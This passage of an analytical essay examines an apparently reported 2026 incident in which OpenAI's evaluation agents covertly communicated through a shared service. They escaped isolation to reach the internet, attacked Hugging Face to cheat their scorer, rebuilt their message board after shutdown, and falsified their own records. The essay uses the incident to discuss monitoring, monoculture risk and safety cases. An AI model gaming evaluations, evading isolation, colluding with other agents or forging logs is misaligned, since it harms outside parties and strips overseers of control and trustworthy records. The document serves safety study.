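OpenAI could explain much of this afterwards. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the agents' conduct partly to training. OpenAI had trained models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes they generalised this to tasks where they should have worked alone. The models also rarely gave up. Before the incident, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

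People could have forecast part of the pattern. Researchers have known for a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well, so it was reasonable to expect agents with impossible tasks to try to cheat. OpenAI's later analysis also found that unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. But the scale surprised even specialists who already knew an attack had taken place. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators admits to assuming that a few agents had escaped separately.

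Agents on the board also developed their own conventions, which nobody could have forecast in detail. For example, an agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July and announced it, but no other agent used it. About five hours later a different agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the earlier attempt, and others copied it. A theory of conventions would predict some system for addressing messages, but not which agent's version would catch on.

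### Two ways of not being independent

The evaluation depended on the agents being independent of one another. They were not, both because they could communicate and because they had so much in common.

If the agents had been unable to reach one another, each could only have acted alone. That limit would have been useful, since Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. The shared service removed the limit by connecting the agents. It also let one message reach every agent that looked, so a discovery didn't have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

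Separating the agents would not have limited how many went wrong individually. About 95% of those involved were copies of one research model, with similar tasks, and had read the same paper about the evaluation. Many came to believe the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so agents that already had the right answer attacked Hugging Face unnecessarily. Because the agents were so similar, one was likely to repeat another's mistake, whereas people in a varied crowd may correct each other.

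The investigators noticed that agents immediately understood terse messages that seemed to leave out too much. They suggest this was because the sender and reader were copies of the same or similar models. An engineer who allows only very short messages between cells may therefore be letting through more information than she thinks.

A calculation shows how much the common model can matter. Suppose that a designer hopes the agents will police one another, and that each agent in the attack has a 1% chance of alerting a human. If the 700 participants decide independently, the chance that none of them does so is

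0.99^700 ≈ 0.0009,

or about one in 1,100. Now suppose instead that 1% of models are of a kind whose copies all report misconduct, and that copies of other models never do. If all 700 agents are copies of one model, the chance of silence is 99%. The average agent is equally likely to report in both cases, but 700 potential informants are worth no more than one in the second.

The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A clear reporting channel might have changed this, but designers still shouldn't count copies of a model as separate safeguards. Telukunta and colleagues cite reviews that call the danger of doing so monoculture risk.

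### Does the incident count against explanation?

Someone who trusts claims based on explanations can say that the reasoning never failed. It is still true that agents which can't reach one another can't act as a group. These agents could reach one another, and OpenAI had the evidence to know it well before July. The technical report from OpenAI gives the dates:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent used the shared service to ask other agents for a missing file. The next day other agents began to find such notes.
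- By 26 May, agents had used information from these notes to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity at around the same time.
- On 27 June, staff following up a security alert found agents using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the service crash. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages.
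- On 7 July, it resumed the evaluations.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know that the message board existed or understand what communication between the agents meant. In safety-case terms, somebody had found a defeater in May, but it never reached the people who relied on the claim it defeated. On this reading, the remedy is to test assumptions, monitor them, and stop when one fails. The explanation OpenAI now has should help, because it suggests changes the company can test, such as removing impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to stop.

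A sceptic can answer that this was no ordinary forgotten assumption, because the agents looked for a way around the barriers, as hail does not with the sensor on the stairs. By 8 July they had a new message board on the rebuilt service, which they reached by a different method. The investigators also found that agents had communicated through other parts of the service and through outside websites. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An engineer can close every channel she knows, but her claim requires that no others exist, and capable agents may search for them harder than she can. If every claim about such a population needs a premise like this, explanation may be a poor basis for claims about capable agents in general.

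The sceptic seems right about some claims and wrong about others. An argument that agents will stay apart because they have no reason to communicate depends on what they want and what they think of, and the incident is strong evidence against relying on it. A payment system's payout limit depends on neither, as long as the agents can't change the system. The claim that a barrier has no gaps falls between these two, and it deserves little confidence until people have tried hard to find one. This service's isolation failed in May and, after a repair, again in July. Two failures are a tiny sample, but an assessor who started with 90% confidence in the isolation should not have returned to 90% after the repair.

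The incident tests explanation-based safety cases only indirectly, though. OpenAI says it designed the environment to isolate the agents. A safety case would have needed an explanation of why agents that shared a service couldn't communicate through it, and a sceptical assessor might have asked for one before the evaluation began. We can't know whether anyone would have given a correct answer.

### What copies and reruns are worth

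Researchers can run the same group of AI agents many times, which they can't do with a crowd leaving a stadium. Salganik and his colleagues needed over 14,000 volunteers to watch eight versions of one music market develop. Ashery and colleagues could run a group of agents 40 times, and could also give an agent any history and record its next choice. This makes it much easier to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes.

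Forty runs give only a rough estimate. If a convention wins in half of them, the estimate of its true chance of winning has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 400 runs. If a harmful outcome never appears in 40 runs, it could still occur in up to 7% of future runs, at the same confidence level. A researcher who needs more precision can usually pay for more runs on computers, unlike with crowds.

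More runs of the same model can't show how a different model would behave. Suppose that an engineer wants to know how AI agents in general handle a certain situation, and tests n agents whose behaviour has a correlation of ρ with one another because of what they share. For estimating an average, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. If ρ is 0.1, then 1,200 agents are worth about ten, and no number of additional copies would be worth more than that. People also share languages and habits, so a crowd has some correlation too, but its members are not copies of one person. To learn about AI agents in general, the engineer should test more models. If she only wants to know about the version she is going to use, many runs of that version are the right evidence.

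That evidence may no longer apply after the supplier updates the model. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related, yet in the convention experiments populations of one model could need a single committed agent to change letters, while populations of the other sometimes changed with none. An operator who replaces one with the other should treat the measured tipping point as out of date, even if the new version does better on every single-agent test. Human crowds change too, but their members aren't all replaced overnight by people who react differently.

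Training can also carry habits from one run to the next. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the shared service in July, but it says the agents that set up the new board had been trained while the earlier one was in use. Restarting the evaluation therefore didn't return the population to its original state. To repeat the evaluation fairly, an engineer has to restore the models as well as the machines they run on.

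Theories about people may not transfer to agents either. The investigators saw no sign of free-riding on the message board, although an economist might expect it in a large group. Agents often gave away discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. In the convention experiments, agents sometimes accepted a loss to hurt their partner's score, despite instructions to maximise their own. An explanation based on self-interest would have underestimated how much agents helped each other in the first setting and how much they harmed each other in the second.

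Reruns were also unavailable when they would have helped most. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model that had done most of the damage and restricted access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't question the model or repeat what it had done. Like investigators of a crowd disaster, they had only records of a single sequence of events.

In some ways these records were richer than any a crowd leaves, because they included the agents' written reasoning. But the agents were trying to deceive the evaluation's scorer and had learned to falsify parts of their own records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records contained false entries. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out better forgeries. An engineer who relies on monitoring should therefore keep at least one record that the agents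 can't change.

The records were also far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an analysis agent did not state explicitly that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had lied. A second analysis by an unrelated model would be a better check than more analysis by the same one.
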